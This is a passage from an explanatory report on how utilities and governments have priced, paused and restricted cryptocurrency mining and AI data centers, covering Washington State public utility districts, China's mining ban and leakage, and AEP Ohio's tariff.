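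Chelan County, in central Washington State, gets its electricity from a public utility district (PUD), which is owned by its customers, governed by elected commissioners, and runs its own hydroelectric dams. The PUD began restricting large loads before Plattsburgh did. In December 2014, after a surge in bitcoin mining, it paused new loads of 1 MW or more for six months, according to Clearing Up's *Rise in Bitcoin Mining Has Chelan PUD Considering New Rate Class* (2015). It was still extending the pause a year later.

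The PUD's staff proposed a special rate for any customer that used at least 250 kWh per square foot per year, the threshold that New York later adopted. The staff favored a market-based rate of 5.036 cents per kWh, but in March 2016 the commissioners chose to base the rate on what the power cost the PUD to produce, as Clearing Up's *Chelan County PUD Tweaks Rate Proposal for High-Density Loads* reported. The PUD would carry the risk of changing power prices, while these customers would pay the full cost of delivery and an upfront charge for new equipment. The rate, Schedule 35, took effect in January 2017 and applied to "server farms and similar technological operations".

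*Bitcoin Mining, Megawatts and the Making of Rates* (Noland, 2016) points out that utilities in the region had faced a similar problem before. In 2000, Puget Sound Energy proposed market-based prices and advance payment for internet companies whose buildings used 10 to 20 times as much electricity per square foot as similar ones. It feared that the companies would fail and leave other customers to pay for unused equipment. The utility withdrew the proposal within two months, and Seattle's city utility found few takers for a similar rate. The dot-com crash then removed much of the demand. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because many of the early companies did disappear, as the utilities had feared, but server farms later became welcome customers and a permanent source of demand.

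Schedule 35 lasted about a year before the PUD decided that miners needed their own rate. By early 2018, after the price of bitcoin soared, the PUD had applications for more than 200 MW, compared with its average load of about 200 MW. On March 19, it stopped accepting and processing applications for cryptocurrency loads. Chelan PUD's *Cryptocurrency Staff Report* argued that miners were much more mobile and less predictable than ordinary server farms.

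The staff argued for market prices because of how the PUD sells its hydropower. The PUD forecasts local demand and sells most of the surplus years ahead, which protects it from dry years and price swings. If miners arrive unexpectedly, it has to buy power to replace what it has already sold. If they leave, it has to sell the excess at whatever price it can get. An unexpected rise in the demand forecast in early 2018 had already forced it to buy 16 MW for 2019, 5 MW for 2020 and 8 MW for 2021. Market pricing would pass the cost of such purchases to miners.

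The new rate, Schedule 36, named cryptocurrency mining, Bitcoin, blockchain and proof-of-work, but it also covered other loads with "similar characteristics". These included high density, a high load factor, portability and sensitivity to volatile prices, and the PUD would decide whether a customer fit. The staff wanted this flexibility because some miners had tried to avoid the classification and the PUD could not see whether a machine was mining or training AI. But the definition was very broad, because a load needed only one of the listed characteristics, and many ordinary factories run steadily enough to have a high load factor.

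Under the staff's proposal, energy would cost about 5.33 cents per kWh: 2.31 cents in fixed charges plus an estimated 3.02 cents for market power. With the demand charge and monthly fee, a 1 MW mine running steadily outside a residential area would pay about 6.2 cents per kWh. The demand charge in residential areas would nearly triple in 2020 because the equipment there was not designed for constant heavy use. Miners would also pay for new capacity in advance. An earlier proposal, described in The Wenatchee World's *PUD proposes new cryptocurrency rates*, set that charge at $270,000 to $388,000 per megawatt for distribution alone.

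The commissioners approved Schedule 36 unanimously on December 3, 2018. They let the staff resume work on existing applications immediately and ended the rest of the moratorium on April 1, 2019, when the new rate was due to start. Unlike New York's regulators, they did not include a jobs test. Local planners had worried that miners would use up capacity that other businesses needed, but the staff justified the price on the basis of cost and risk. Commissioner Garry Arseneault said he wanted to "embrace the potential of this technology" while protecting what the county had, according to Lake Chelan Now's *Moratorium on new requests to end the same day*.

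The expected surge in mining did not happen. By August 2023, four operators of mines and data centers were using a combined 9 MW. It is unclear how much the new rate contributed, because Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply during 2018, the PUD had stopped taking applications for a year, and some of the original applicants may never have intended to build. The staff had doubted that the new rate would deter many miners, since it was still low by national standards.

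In 2023, the commissioners moved data centers out of Schedule 35 and into the miners' class, so the two businesses again paid the same price. They also let the class buy power at production cost until its members together used 10 MW. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers* gives the energy price below that limit as 3.04 cents per kWh. Above it, the PUD would blend in market power at 12 cents, for a price of 6.03 cents. Plattsburgh's formula gives the same result for a class that uses 15 MW and gets the first 10 MW at production cost:

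(10 × 3.04 + 5 × 12) ÷ 15 = 6.03 cents per kWh

Chelan thus created a small quota of cheap power for computing. If one customer in the class grows, the others pay more, but households do not. The PUD also limited each connection to 3 MW and billed customers for at least 90% of the electricity they had reserved. If a substation ran short, it would cut their power first.

Larger data centers have to negotiate under a framework the PUD adopted in 2024 for large loads of any kind, including factories. They can buy market power through the PUD or seek a contract for surplus hydropower. *Commissioners consider powering data center in a way that protects reliability, rates* (Hansen, 2025) reports that Microsoft paid $86.5 million in advance for a substation and other equipment to serve its data center in the town of Malaga. The proposed contract offered up to 18 MW of surplus hydropower at market-based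 prices for five months, after which the PUD had no obligation to supply hydropower. After a decade of changing definitions, the PUD was treating its largest computing customer mainly according to size and cost.

### Grant County: a rate for risky industries

Neighboring Grant County also has a public utility district with cheap hydropower, but its commissioners defined the new rate class by the risk of the customer's business. The PUD said that in 2017 miners had requested 1,500 MW, compared with an average load of 600 MW. Miners who later challenged the rate in court argued that the PUD had exaggerated demand and had not tried to find out how many applicants were serious, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020). The Columbia Basin Herald reported that actual mining load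 averaged only 8.7 MW in 2017. The PUD's engineers had to process the requests even if most were speculative.

The PUD paused new requests while it worked on a response. In August 2018, after eleven public meetings, the commissioners voted 5 to 0 for Rate Schedule 17, a price for "evolving industries" such as cryptocurrency mining. They also split the interconnection queue in two so that traditional customers would get service first. A miner willing to pay the full price could still wait behind a food-processing company that applied later.

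The staff used three kinds of risk to decide whether an industry belonged in the class:

- **Regulatory risk:** new rules could make the industry unviable.
- **Business risk:** the customer could shut down or shrink because it depended on the value of one main product in an unproven industry.
- **Concentration risk:** the industry could become a large share of the PUD's load. The staff would begin to evaluate this when existing customers and applicants together exceeded 5% of the total, or about 30 MW.

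These risks mattered because a power contract required the PUD to commit permanently to buying more energy when local demand grew. If the new customers then left, the PUD would have to resell that energy, and its remaining customers would cover any loss, along with the cost of unused equipment.

The three tests don't refer to mining, but miners were the only customers in the class when the rate began. Commissioner Larry Schaapman rejected the miners' comparison of themselves to data centers. "You can only do one thing — mine bitcoin," he told them, according to KPQ's *Grant PUD to Implement Evolving Industry Rate in April*. He was describing what the computers did, but this limit also affects financial risk, because a Bitcoin machine has no other use if the price of bitcoin collapses.

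The tests could also apply to AI. A company that sells only AI services may depend on one unproven product and face new regulation. A 100 MW site would be about 17% of a 600 MW system, far above the 5% threshold.

Jobs came up at a commission workshop in July 2018 (Schweizer, 2018), but the tests did not require jobs or local investment. A miner therefore could not have avoided the rate by hiring more people, although a miner in New York could have, at least in principle.

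Grant PUD phased in the increase to make it easier on existing miners. It added 15% of the difference between the old and new prices in 2019, another 35% in 2020 and the last 50% in 2021. Its *Phase-in of new evolving industry rate begins April 1* gives the starting and final prices for small customers, and International Business Times' *Bitcoin Mining* gives the old price for larger ones. The prices for 2019 and 2020 follow from the percentages.

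| Customer's peak demand | Old price (cents per kWh) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 kilowatts | 4.9 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| 200 kilowatts or more | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

The final price for larger miners was 7.097 cents per kWh for energy, plus a demand charge of $6 per kilowatt and $1,000 a month. This was three times the old price and well above the 6.2 cents a similar mine would have paid under Chelan's proposal.

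An increase of that size can close a mine. At the mining revenue of early December 2026, even the recent Antminer S21 XP would earn enough to cover its power at the 2020 price but not at the final one. At the final price, a company with the median AI cloud revenue would spend only about 8% of that revenue on power.

The average mining load in Grant County reached 22.5 MW in 2020, more than two and a half times the 2017 figure, even though the electricity price for miners had begun to rise. By January 2021, mining had fallen so far that it no longer qualified as an evolving industry, according to Schweizer (2021), in *Cryptocurrency rates subject of Grant PUD commission discussion*. The commissioners then had to discuss what to charge the remaining miners. The higher electricity price may have driven miners away, but the timing does not prove it, because miners also respond to the price of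 bitcoin and to offers elsewhere.

The fall in demand exposed a problem with defining a class by concentration. If a high price drives away enough customers, the industry is no longer a concentrated risk, which was the reason for the high price. If Grant PUD then lowers the price, the customers may return. The PUD can still use its *Rate Schedule No. 17*, however, and issued a version with prices effective from April 2026. The schedule applies the evolving-industry price to everything on a meter if any part of the load counts as an evolving industry.

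## Did the mining restrictions reduce energy use, emissions and bills?

China's 2021 ban reduced electricity use in its mining provinces, but miners cancelled much of the saving by moving abroad, and some later resumed mining in China secretly. Economists call this leakage, the part of a local reduction that is lost because the activity moves elsewhere or owners put their machines to another use. The evidence on bills comes mainly from upstate New York, where researchers estimated how much mining raised bills but did not test whether the restrictions lowered them.

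### Electricity use in China

George and colleagues compared the four provinces that hosted about 90% of Chinese mining (Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan) with the other 27, using monthly data from January 2018 to July 2023. They took the change in electricity use in the mining provinces after May 2021 and subtracted the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of anything that hit all provinces equally in a given month, such as a national slowdown. They also adjusted for weather, seasons and each province's long-run trend.

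Electricity use in the average mining province fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or 5%, relative to the other provinces. The total reduction across the four mining provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of China's electricity consumption. That is 56 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Portugal uses.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 2,480 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. Weighting the other provinces to resemble the mining provinces before the ban gives a fall of 1,039 GWh, with a range that barely excludes zero.

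Other events in 2021 could also have reduced electricity use in these provinces. The study adjusted for stricter COVID-19 lockdowns, weaker local economies (measured by the brightness of lights at night) and official warnings to nine provinces that had missed their energy targets. These adjustments changed the estimate very little, to between 1,127 and 1,247 GWh.

But the drops in consumption do not match where the miners were. Inner Mongolia accounts for 61% of the total drop. Sichuan's consumption did not fall at all, even though Sichuan and Yunnan together hosted 63% of China's mining in the wet summer months, when hydropower is cheap, and 30% in the dry winter months. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that Sichuan enforced the ban less strictly and that miners there could hide at small dams off the grid.

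Inner Mongolia's large fall may have had other causes. The region closed its cryptocurrency mines as part of a broader plan to meet energy targets, which could have restricted other industries too. It was not among the nine provinces that received warnings, so the adjustment for those warnings would not account for its plan. Coal prices were also rising sharply, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023). Expensive coal could have hurt factories more in provinces that depend on it.

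Using the other provinces for comparison may also overstate how much China's total consumption fell. After the ban, each mining province sent an average of 1,679 GWh a month more to the rest of the country, partly because two large new dams had opened. If the receiving provinces had been short of power, they would have used some of this extra supply, and the gap between the two groups would have widened by more than total consumption fell. The 4,679 GWh may therefore include power that factories elsewhere in China used instead.

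### How much mining moved abroad

Trade records show that some of the machines left China. George and colleagues found that China's exports of mining equipment to six other mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products, such as scanners and keyboards. American imports of mining machines rose by 58% in a similar comparison. Within the United States, the equipment went mainly to states that already had large mines, including Texas and Georgia.

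Electricity use in five American mining states then rose relative to other states, by an average of 416 GWh a month per state and 2,078 GWh a month in total. Commercial and industrial customers accounted for the increase, while household use did not rise.

The paper reports leakage of 31% for electricity use and 37% for power generation from fossil fuels. The net saving would then be about 2,950 to 3,230 GWh a month, after subtracting leakage from the fall of 4,679 GWh. The paper gives a net saving of 4,675 GWh, almost the same as the fall in China alone, because that figure comes from a different calculation that contains an error.

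That calculation uses a joint analysis of both countries, in which monthly electricity use in the average American mining state rose by 419 GWh. The figure for China, −1,692 GWh, is the difference between the Chinese and American effects, so the change in a Chinese mining province is 419 − 1,692, or −1,273 GWh. The paper uses the full −1,692 instead. The table shows the effect of correcting this and the results of analyzing each country separately.

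| Calculation (GWh a month) | Fall in China | Rise in US | Leakage | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, as published | 6,768 | 2,094 | 31% | 4,675 |
| Electricity use, corrected | 5,094 | 2,094 | 41% | 3,000 |
| Electricity use, separate analyses | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% | 2,601 |
| Fossil generation, as published | 5,684 | 2,130 | 37% | 3,554 |
| Fossil generation, corrected | 3,980 | 2,130 | 54% | 1,850 |
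| Fossil generation, separate analyses | 3,813 | 2,056 | 54% | 1,757 |

Based on the paper's estimates, mining that moved to the United States cancelled about two-fifths of the electricity saving and just over half of the reduction in fossil-fuel generation.

The American figures also have weaknesses. Georgia hosted 31% of US mining at the end of 2021 and Texas 11% (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining – new data reveal a surprising resurgence*, 2022). Yet estimated electricity use rose by 795 GWh a month in Texas and only 172 GWh in Georgia. California had the second-largest rise, 759 GWh, although George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there. Treating California as a non-mining state reduces the American increase to about 1,250 GWh and leakage to 27%. American mining was already expanding quickly in early 2021, so some of the growth would have happened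 without the ban.

Leakage to other countries would push the total up. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) gives each country's share of Bitcoin's computing power at the end of April and in August 2021. The US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Part of each increase came from the loss of China's share, which raised every other country's share even if it added no machines. The network lost 38% of its computing power in June. If nobody else had added machines, the US share would have risen to about 27%, Kazakhstan's to 13% and Russia's to 11%. Beyond that effect, Russia gained little by August, while Kazakhstan gained more than half as much as the United States. Estecahandy reports that mining companies in Kazakhstan were flooded with calls from machine owners who wanted to move there.

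George and colleagues had no monthly consumption data for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran, but they examined power generation in Canada, Malaysia, Russia and Kazakhstan. They found an average rise of 774 GWh a month per country, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Four such increases would total about 3,100 GWh a month, enough to cancel the rest of China's reduction, so very high leakage can't be ruled out. The leakage to Kazakhstan was partly temporary, because power shortages and official restrictions soon cut mining there.

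After China banned mining, Bitcoin's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban. The ban may still have saved electricity, because newer machines use less energy per guess and the network might have grown even larger without the ban.

### Emissions

The drop in fossil generation in the mining provinces cut China's carbon dioxide emissions by about 3.9 million tons a month, or 0.35% of the national total, according to George and colleagues. Subtracting the American increase, at the same emissions rate per MWh, leaves a net saving of about 1.8 million tons a month. The true figure depends on which fuels the power plants burned and on what happened in Kazakhstan.

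Fossil generation fell even in Yunnan, which gets more than 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. Wind and solar farms usually produce as much as conditions allow, so plants that burn fuel tend to meet any extra demand. A miner who buys hydropower can also leave another customer to buy coal power. The new dams could have displaced fossil generation without any ban, but the two largest falls were in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where hydropower capacity changed little.

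In the United States, old coal plants supplied much of the extra power. George and colleagues examined about 1,250 fossil-fuel plants and found that older coal plants in mining states produced about 42 GWh a month more after the ban, an increase of 10%. These plants ran almost two hours longer each day than otherwise expected, while similar plants in other states cut their output. Gas plants and newer coal plants showed no clear change.

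Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how the ban affected Bitcoin's emissions. The Cambridge center cites a 2022 paper in *Joule* by de Vries and colleagues, which concluded that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023) notes that the investment firm CoinShares argued instead that the ban had less effect than most estimates suggest, and mainly reduced the seasonal swings in emissions caused by the use of Chinese hydropower in summer.

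Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers assign emissions to miners. Most earlier estimates used the average fuel mix where the miners were, so a miner's estimated emissions rose sharply after a move from a hydropower province to a coal-dependent state. George and colleagues instead measured which plants changed their output, and found that fossil fuels supplied most of the extra power in both countries. Their method is better suited to judging the ban because it estimates what would have happened without the miners. In China, the fall in fossil generation equaled 81% of the fall in electricity use, while in the United States the rise in fossil generation equaled 99% of the rise in use. Emissions per MWh could therefore have increased after the move even as total emissions fell.

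### The return of mining to China

Many miners kept operating in China, although estimates of leakage assume that they stopped or left. Cambridge's data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30.5 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners had continued throughout and used foreign internet connections to hide their location. Ireland and Germany appeared to host several percent of world mining at the time, although the researchers knew of no significant mines there.

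Chinese officials also acted as if miners were still there. In November 2021, a spokesperson for the planning agency called mining "extremely harmful", and Fortune (2021) read her comments as a sign that the ban had not fully expelled miners. Officials searched for hidden mines by looking for unusual electricity use and internet addresses linked to mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings, but Forkast reported that these searches had limits.

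Sales of mining machines are a useful check on the location data because miners cannot disguise them by changing their internet addresses. The manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Some Chinese buyers may have sent the machines abroad, but the increase is consistent with the location data.

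China had 14% of world mining in late 2025. If its machines were as efficient as the world average, they used about 27 TWh a year, based on Cambridge's estimate of 190 TWh for the whole network. That is almost half of the 56 TWh that George and colleagues attribute to the ban. Their data end in July 2023, so they miss much of this recovery.

Enforcement may still reduce mining. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumors of police raids that October. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) estimates that China's computing power fell by 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, leaving it with 12.2% of the global total, and attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low bitcoin prices were also pushing miners out of business worldwide, but American computing power still grew by 7% over that year.

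### Ethereum's switch away from proof-of-work

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended all mining on September 15, 2022, without a government ban. Its developers replaced proof-of-work with proof-of-stake, which chooses who adds each block at random, with odds proportional to the coins each participant has pledged as collateral. Because computers no longer compete by guessing, the new method uses an estimated 99.95% less energy. Alex de Vries, who models cryptocurrency energy use, told Taipei Times (2022) that the network's consumption had fallen by more than 99%.

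George and colleagues adjusted hourly American electricity use for weather, season and time of day, then looked for a sudden drop at the moment of the switch. They found a drop of 16.6 GWh per hour, or 3.2% of national electricity use, when they used the 30 days on either side, and 6.8 GWh per hour when they used a full year on either side.

Both figures are implausibly large. Before the switch, Ethereum used about as much electricity worldwide as New Zealand, according to Taipei Times. New Zealand uses roughly 40 TWh a year. The estimated American drop would come to between 60 and 145 TWh a year. Even the lower figure is one and a half times what all the world's Ethereum miners would have used, and many of them were outside the United States. George and colleagues' own comparison, with Paraguay or Ghana, makes the mismatch worse, because both countries use less electricity than New Zealand.

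The regional results also suggest that something else was reducing demand. The paper reports a larger drop in regions with more Ethereum nodes, which are computers that keep a copy of its ledger, but those regions use more electricity to begin with. Demand fell by about 2.9% in the ten grid operator regions with the most nodes and by nearly 6% in those with the fewest. The state figures fit the paper's explanation better, with drops of 3.9% in the ten states with the most nodes and 1.8% in those with the fewest. Demand for air conditioning also falls in mid-September, and the adjustment for weather may not have removed all of that effect.

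Some miners used their chips to mine other coins. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics processors, which can also mine several smaller cryptocurrencies. Just after Ethereum's switch away from mining, the computing power of five other coins rose by a combined 245 terahashes (trillion guesses) per second, equal to 30% of Ethereum's 830 before the switch. Bitcoin, which requires specialized machines, showed no such jump.

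The 30% is a rough figure because a guess on one network can take more work than a guess on another. In addition, Litecoin and Dogecoin, which account for 60 of the 245 terahashes, are mined mainly with specialized machines. Ethereum Classic, whose puzzle closely resembles Ethereum's old one, gained 140 terahashes, equal to 17% of Ethereum's former computing power.

The authors consider 30% a minimum, because owners could later sell their processors for other uses. But the use of these processors to mine other coins could also have declined over time. The smaller networks pay out a limited number of coins, so each new miner reduces what the others earn, and some would eventually have switched off their machines.

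### Bills and local economies

Benetton and colleagues estimated what mining cost other electricity customers in upstate New York. Wholesale prices there depend on the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand, so a new mine can also raise prices for customers in other towns. To isolate the effect of mining, they used the price of bitcoin, because miners use more electricity when it rises but households have no obvious reason to.

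One study found that mining cost the average household an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168. In total, households paid $204 million more and small businesses $92 million more. Local governments collected almost $40 million in extra revenue, or about 14% of these added costs. Electricity producers gained an estimated $62 million or more.

These figures may be too high. An extra $88 a year is about 7% of New York's average household bill of $107 a month. In Plattsburgh, where two mines used about a tenth of the electricity, the average bill increase was a little over 6% in January 2018, one of the worst months. Mining seems unlikely to have had a similar effect throughout the year across all of upstate New York.

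The method could explain part of this. Bitcoin has a single price each month, so the authors may have attributed to mining other changes in New York's electricity prices that happened at the same time. For example, Bitcoin was near its peak in the unusually cold winter of 2017–18. The authors got similar results after adjusting for temperature, but cold weather can also raise the price of the gas that power plants burn. Two of the authors received funding from Ripple, a cryptocurrency company whose main coin does not use proof-of-work.

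The results suggest that a mining ban in one town would do little to lower its residents' bills if the miners moved elsewhere on the same wholesale grid. Benetton and colleagues warn that a ban would probably shift the problem to other communities and cost the town tax revenue. They suggest special prices or changing quotas instead. Plattsburgh was an exception because it had its own quota of cheap hydropower, so its residents gained directly when a mine left or paid for its own extra supply.

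In China, provinces set electricity prices and rarely changed them, so a new mine could not raise other customers' bills, but it could leave them with less power. Benetton and colleagues compared inland Chinese cities with and without mines, and estimated that after mining arrived, annual investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19%, wages by 10% and local economic output by 8.2%. *CryptoMining*, an early draft by Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2019), found that mining raised energy use by 10%, mainly from fossil fuels.

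Mining could have displaced other businesses by taking power that factories needed. But miners look for cheap surplus electricity, which is easiest to find where factories are already closing. Even after the analysis adjusted for temperature, electricity prices and distance from power plants, a city already in decline could still look as if mining had harmed it. The results support the idea that mining can displace other businesses, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

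### How much leakage to expect from AI restrictions

Leakage matters most when the goal is to reduce emissions. A local power shortage eases when a large customer leaves, wherever it goes, but emissions fall only if the customer then uses less power or cleaner power.

George and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to cause leakage, even though AI data centers are harder to move than mines, because companies can send work to other sites and use AI chips for other tasks, such as rendering video or analyzing data. They did not measure leakage from any AI policy, so their percentages for mining are not forecasts for AI.

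The cost of an AI data center discourages its owner from moving elsewhere mainly after it is built. A moratorium on new data centers applies before developers have spent most of that money, so they can still build in another county or country, as some did when they chose Johor, Malaysia, over Singapore. Restrictions on new projects could therefore cause more leakage than charges on existing data centers.

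Some AI services are harder to move abroad. Those that must respond very quickly benefit from being near their users, and some customers need to keep their data in a particular country. Training has fewer of these constraints, since a company can train a model in one country and run it in another. A company with spare servers abroad can also redirect work to them without moving equipment.

The effect of scarce grid connections on leakage depends on what limits the industry's growth. Suppose a state refuses a 300 MW data center. If the developer has already ordered the chips and another state has 300 MW available, the chips will run there and leakage will be close to 100%. If AI companies have already claimed all the available power elsewhere, the project cannot move, and leakage will be close to zero until someone builds new capacity. If the developer responds by building a gas-fired plant,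 leakage can occur without a grid connection, possibly with higher emissions.

AI lacks Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, which lets the remaining miners earn more when others shut down. When an AI data center closes, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive, which encourages others to build but also leads some customers to use less. Leakage, the shift of energy use to other places, could therefore be lower than in mining, though the people who lose access would be worse off.

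Electricity use can also shift from mining to AI at the same site. Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and attributes part of the recent fall in American mining to sites that are converting. If a surcharge on mining causes a mine to close, its owner could sell the site to an AI company, which might use the same number of megawatts for more hours of the year.

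## What pauses, charges and connection rules do AI data centers now face?

Most of the new American rules for AI data centers depend on a site's size or the costs it could impose on others, rather than on what its computers do. States and towns have paused construction while they write standards. Utilities have introduced longer contracts and higher minimum payments, many of them similar to those miners faced in New York and Washington State. In Ohio, requests for power fell sharply once developers had to commit money, but there is little evidence yet of the effect on other customers' bills.

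### Pauses by states and towns

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill would have halted construction of data centers above 20 MW for more than a year and created a council to help towns examine proposals. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project expected to bring jobs to Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor*. By contrast, when Plattsburgh's council restricted cryptocurrency mining in 2018, it reserved the right to exempt companies that had already invested heavily.

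Lawmakers had proposed moratoria in at least a dozen states by then, but only Maine's bill had passed even one chamber. Governors have since acted without waiting for legislation. New York began a statewide pause in the summer of 2026, and in October Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a "de facto" moratorium and says it followed a ban on projects involving state land. Data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, so an environmental agency can delay a project even though it has no authority over the power supply.

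A proposed national pause has made less progress. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Congress has not passed the bill. Unlike Maine's bill, it applies specifically to AI. Developers could not avoid the pause by moving a project to another state, but they could by moving it abroad.

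Local pauses spread much faster. In April, AP counted only "a handful" of counties and municipalities with a moratorium. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures were temporary halts while officials wrote development standards, and hundreds of local governments were considering how to restrain the industry.

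In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). The measures included bans, moratoria and milder limits. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites concern about electricity costs and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also points to pollution. A data center is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already organizing against it, so these places are not a random sample. Still, near-unanimous results across 10 states suggest that developers will lose most such votes.

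The mining moratoria were most useful when officials used the time to write a permanent rule. Plattsburgh ended its pause early because it had a new rate and new safety rules, and Chelan County ended its own when its mining rate took effect. If a moratorium expires without a new rule, other customers are exposed to the same costs as before. Developers can also keep adding requests to the queue during a pause, as they did during a long one in Ohio.

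### AEP Ohio's first proposal: a separate class for miners

AEP Ohio, a utility with 1.5 million customers, stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. Demand from data centers there grew from 100 MW in 2020 to about 600 MW by April 2024, and signed contracts would raise it to 5,000 MW by 2030, according to *Direct Testimony of Lisa O. Kelso* (Kelso, 2024). Kelso, a company vice president, testified that more than 50 other customers had asked for over 30,000 MW at some 90 sites. The utility's total peak demand had been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years.

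Central Ohio imports its power over high-voltage lines, so new demand there can require new lines even if power plants elsewhere have spare capacity. AEP Ohio's engineers calculated that 1,500 MW of demand beyond the first 10,000 MW would overload equipment across the region and might require a new extra-high-voltage line. They expected to need three new lines at 4,500 MW beyond that level.

In May 2024, the utility proposed two new rate classes, one for data centers of 25 MW or more and one for "mobile data centers" of 1 MW or more, such as cryptocurrency mines. Customers in both would have had to pay for at least 90% of the capacity they reserved. The American Public Power Association describes this as a ten-year commitment.

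Kelso gave much the same reasons for treating miners separately as Chelan's staff had in 2018. She testified that many mines had no structure fixed to the ground and that some miners had come and gone within a couple of years, whereas data centers required enormous investment. But she grouped miners and data centers together when comparing jobs. Ninety-five other businesses that had recently opened or expanded in the area supported about 25 jobs per megawatt, while data centers supported less than one.

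The separate class for mining was dropped during negotiations. The final tariff, or schedule of prices and terms, puts mobile data centers in the same class as other data centers and applies only to new loads above 25 MW, so it excludes a 5 MW mine that the first proposal would have covered. AEP Ohio gave up special treatment for the small, mobile customers it had described as the most likely to leave, but kept it for customers whose requests could force it to build new lines.

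### How the final tariff works

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the tariff on July 9, 2025, and told AEP Ohio to end its moratorium, as PUCO (2025) announced. The commission's order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case, sets out the terms. A developer goes through these steps:

1. **Request a study.** The developer must own or lease the site, or hold an option on it, and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. It has to name the location, the final load and the pace at which the load will grow.
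2. **Sign within 60 days.** If the developer cancels, or delays the project by more than a year, it must reimburse the utility for everything spent on building the connection. This obligation ends when construction does.
3. **Post collateral.** A company without a strong credit rating must provide a guarantee from its parent company, or cash or a letter of credit worth half of its minimum charges under the contract.
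4. **Ramp up over as many as four years.** The contracted capacity must be at least 50% of the final amount in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.
5. **Pay a minimum for eight more years.** The customer owes demand charges on up to 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses much less.
6. **Pay to leave early.** The customer can leave after five of those eight years. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the exit fee as three years of payments.

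The tariff also bars data centers from a program that bases a customer's transmission charge on its demand when the whole grid peaks. Customers in that program can save money by cutting their use during those few hours, which miners can do easily. But when one customer saves this way, others can end up paying more of the fixed cost of the lines.

### A customer that reserves too much

Suppose that a developer contracts for 100 MW but uses only 40 MW. At a demand charge of $15 per kilowatt per month, it would owe $600,000 a month for what it used. If it must pay for 85% of its contract, it owes:

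100,000 kilowatts × 0.85 × $15 = $1,275,000 a month

The extra $675,000 pays for 45 MW of capacity that the utility reserved and the customer didn't use. At a steady 95% load factor, the site's demand charges come to $46 per MWh instead of $22. The minimum applies to kilowatts of demand, so the customer does not have to buy electricity it doesn't use, although news reports sometimes describe the rule that way. AEP Ohio's customers can buy their electricity from other suppliers.

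In Ohio, the minimum capacity a customer must pay for depends on the size of its contract. The customer pays for 15 MW of the first 25 MW, 85% of the next 50 MW and everything above 75 MW, so the minimum for a 100 MW contract is 82.5 MW. The total is capped at 85% of the contract, which limits the minimum for contracts above about 117 MW. A second test applies to customers whose demand has fallen. If a customer with a 100 MW contract had a billed demand of 100 MW at any time in the previous 11 months, it would have to pay for 85 MW.

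The previous rules set the minimum at 60%, according to Kelso, or 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. At 60%, the same customer would have owed $900,000 a month.

The higher minimum makes it expensive to reserve capacity that may go unused. A developer that expects to use 40 MW and contracts for 40 MW pays $600,000 a month. If it reserves 100 MW but never uses more than 40 MW, it pays $637,500 more. The charge would still take only 2.4% of the median revenue of companies renting out AI computing, compared with 13% to 20% for a miner with recent machines. The tariff is therefore unlikely to deter an AI company with paying customers, but it could deter a developer who has a site and no tenant.

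### How the terms compare with those for miners

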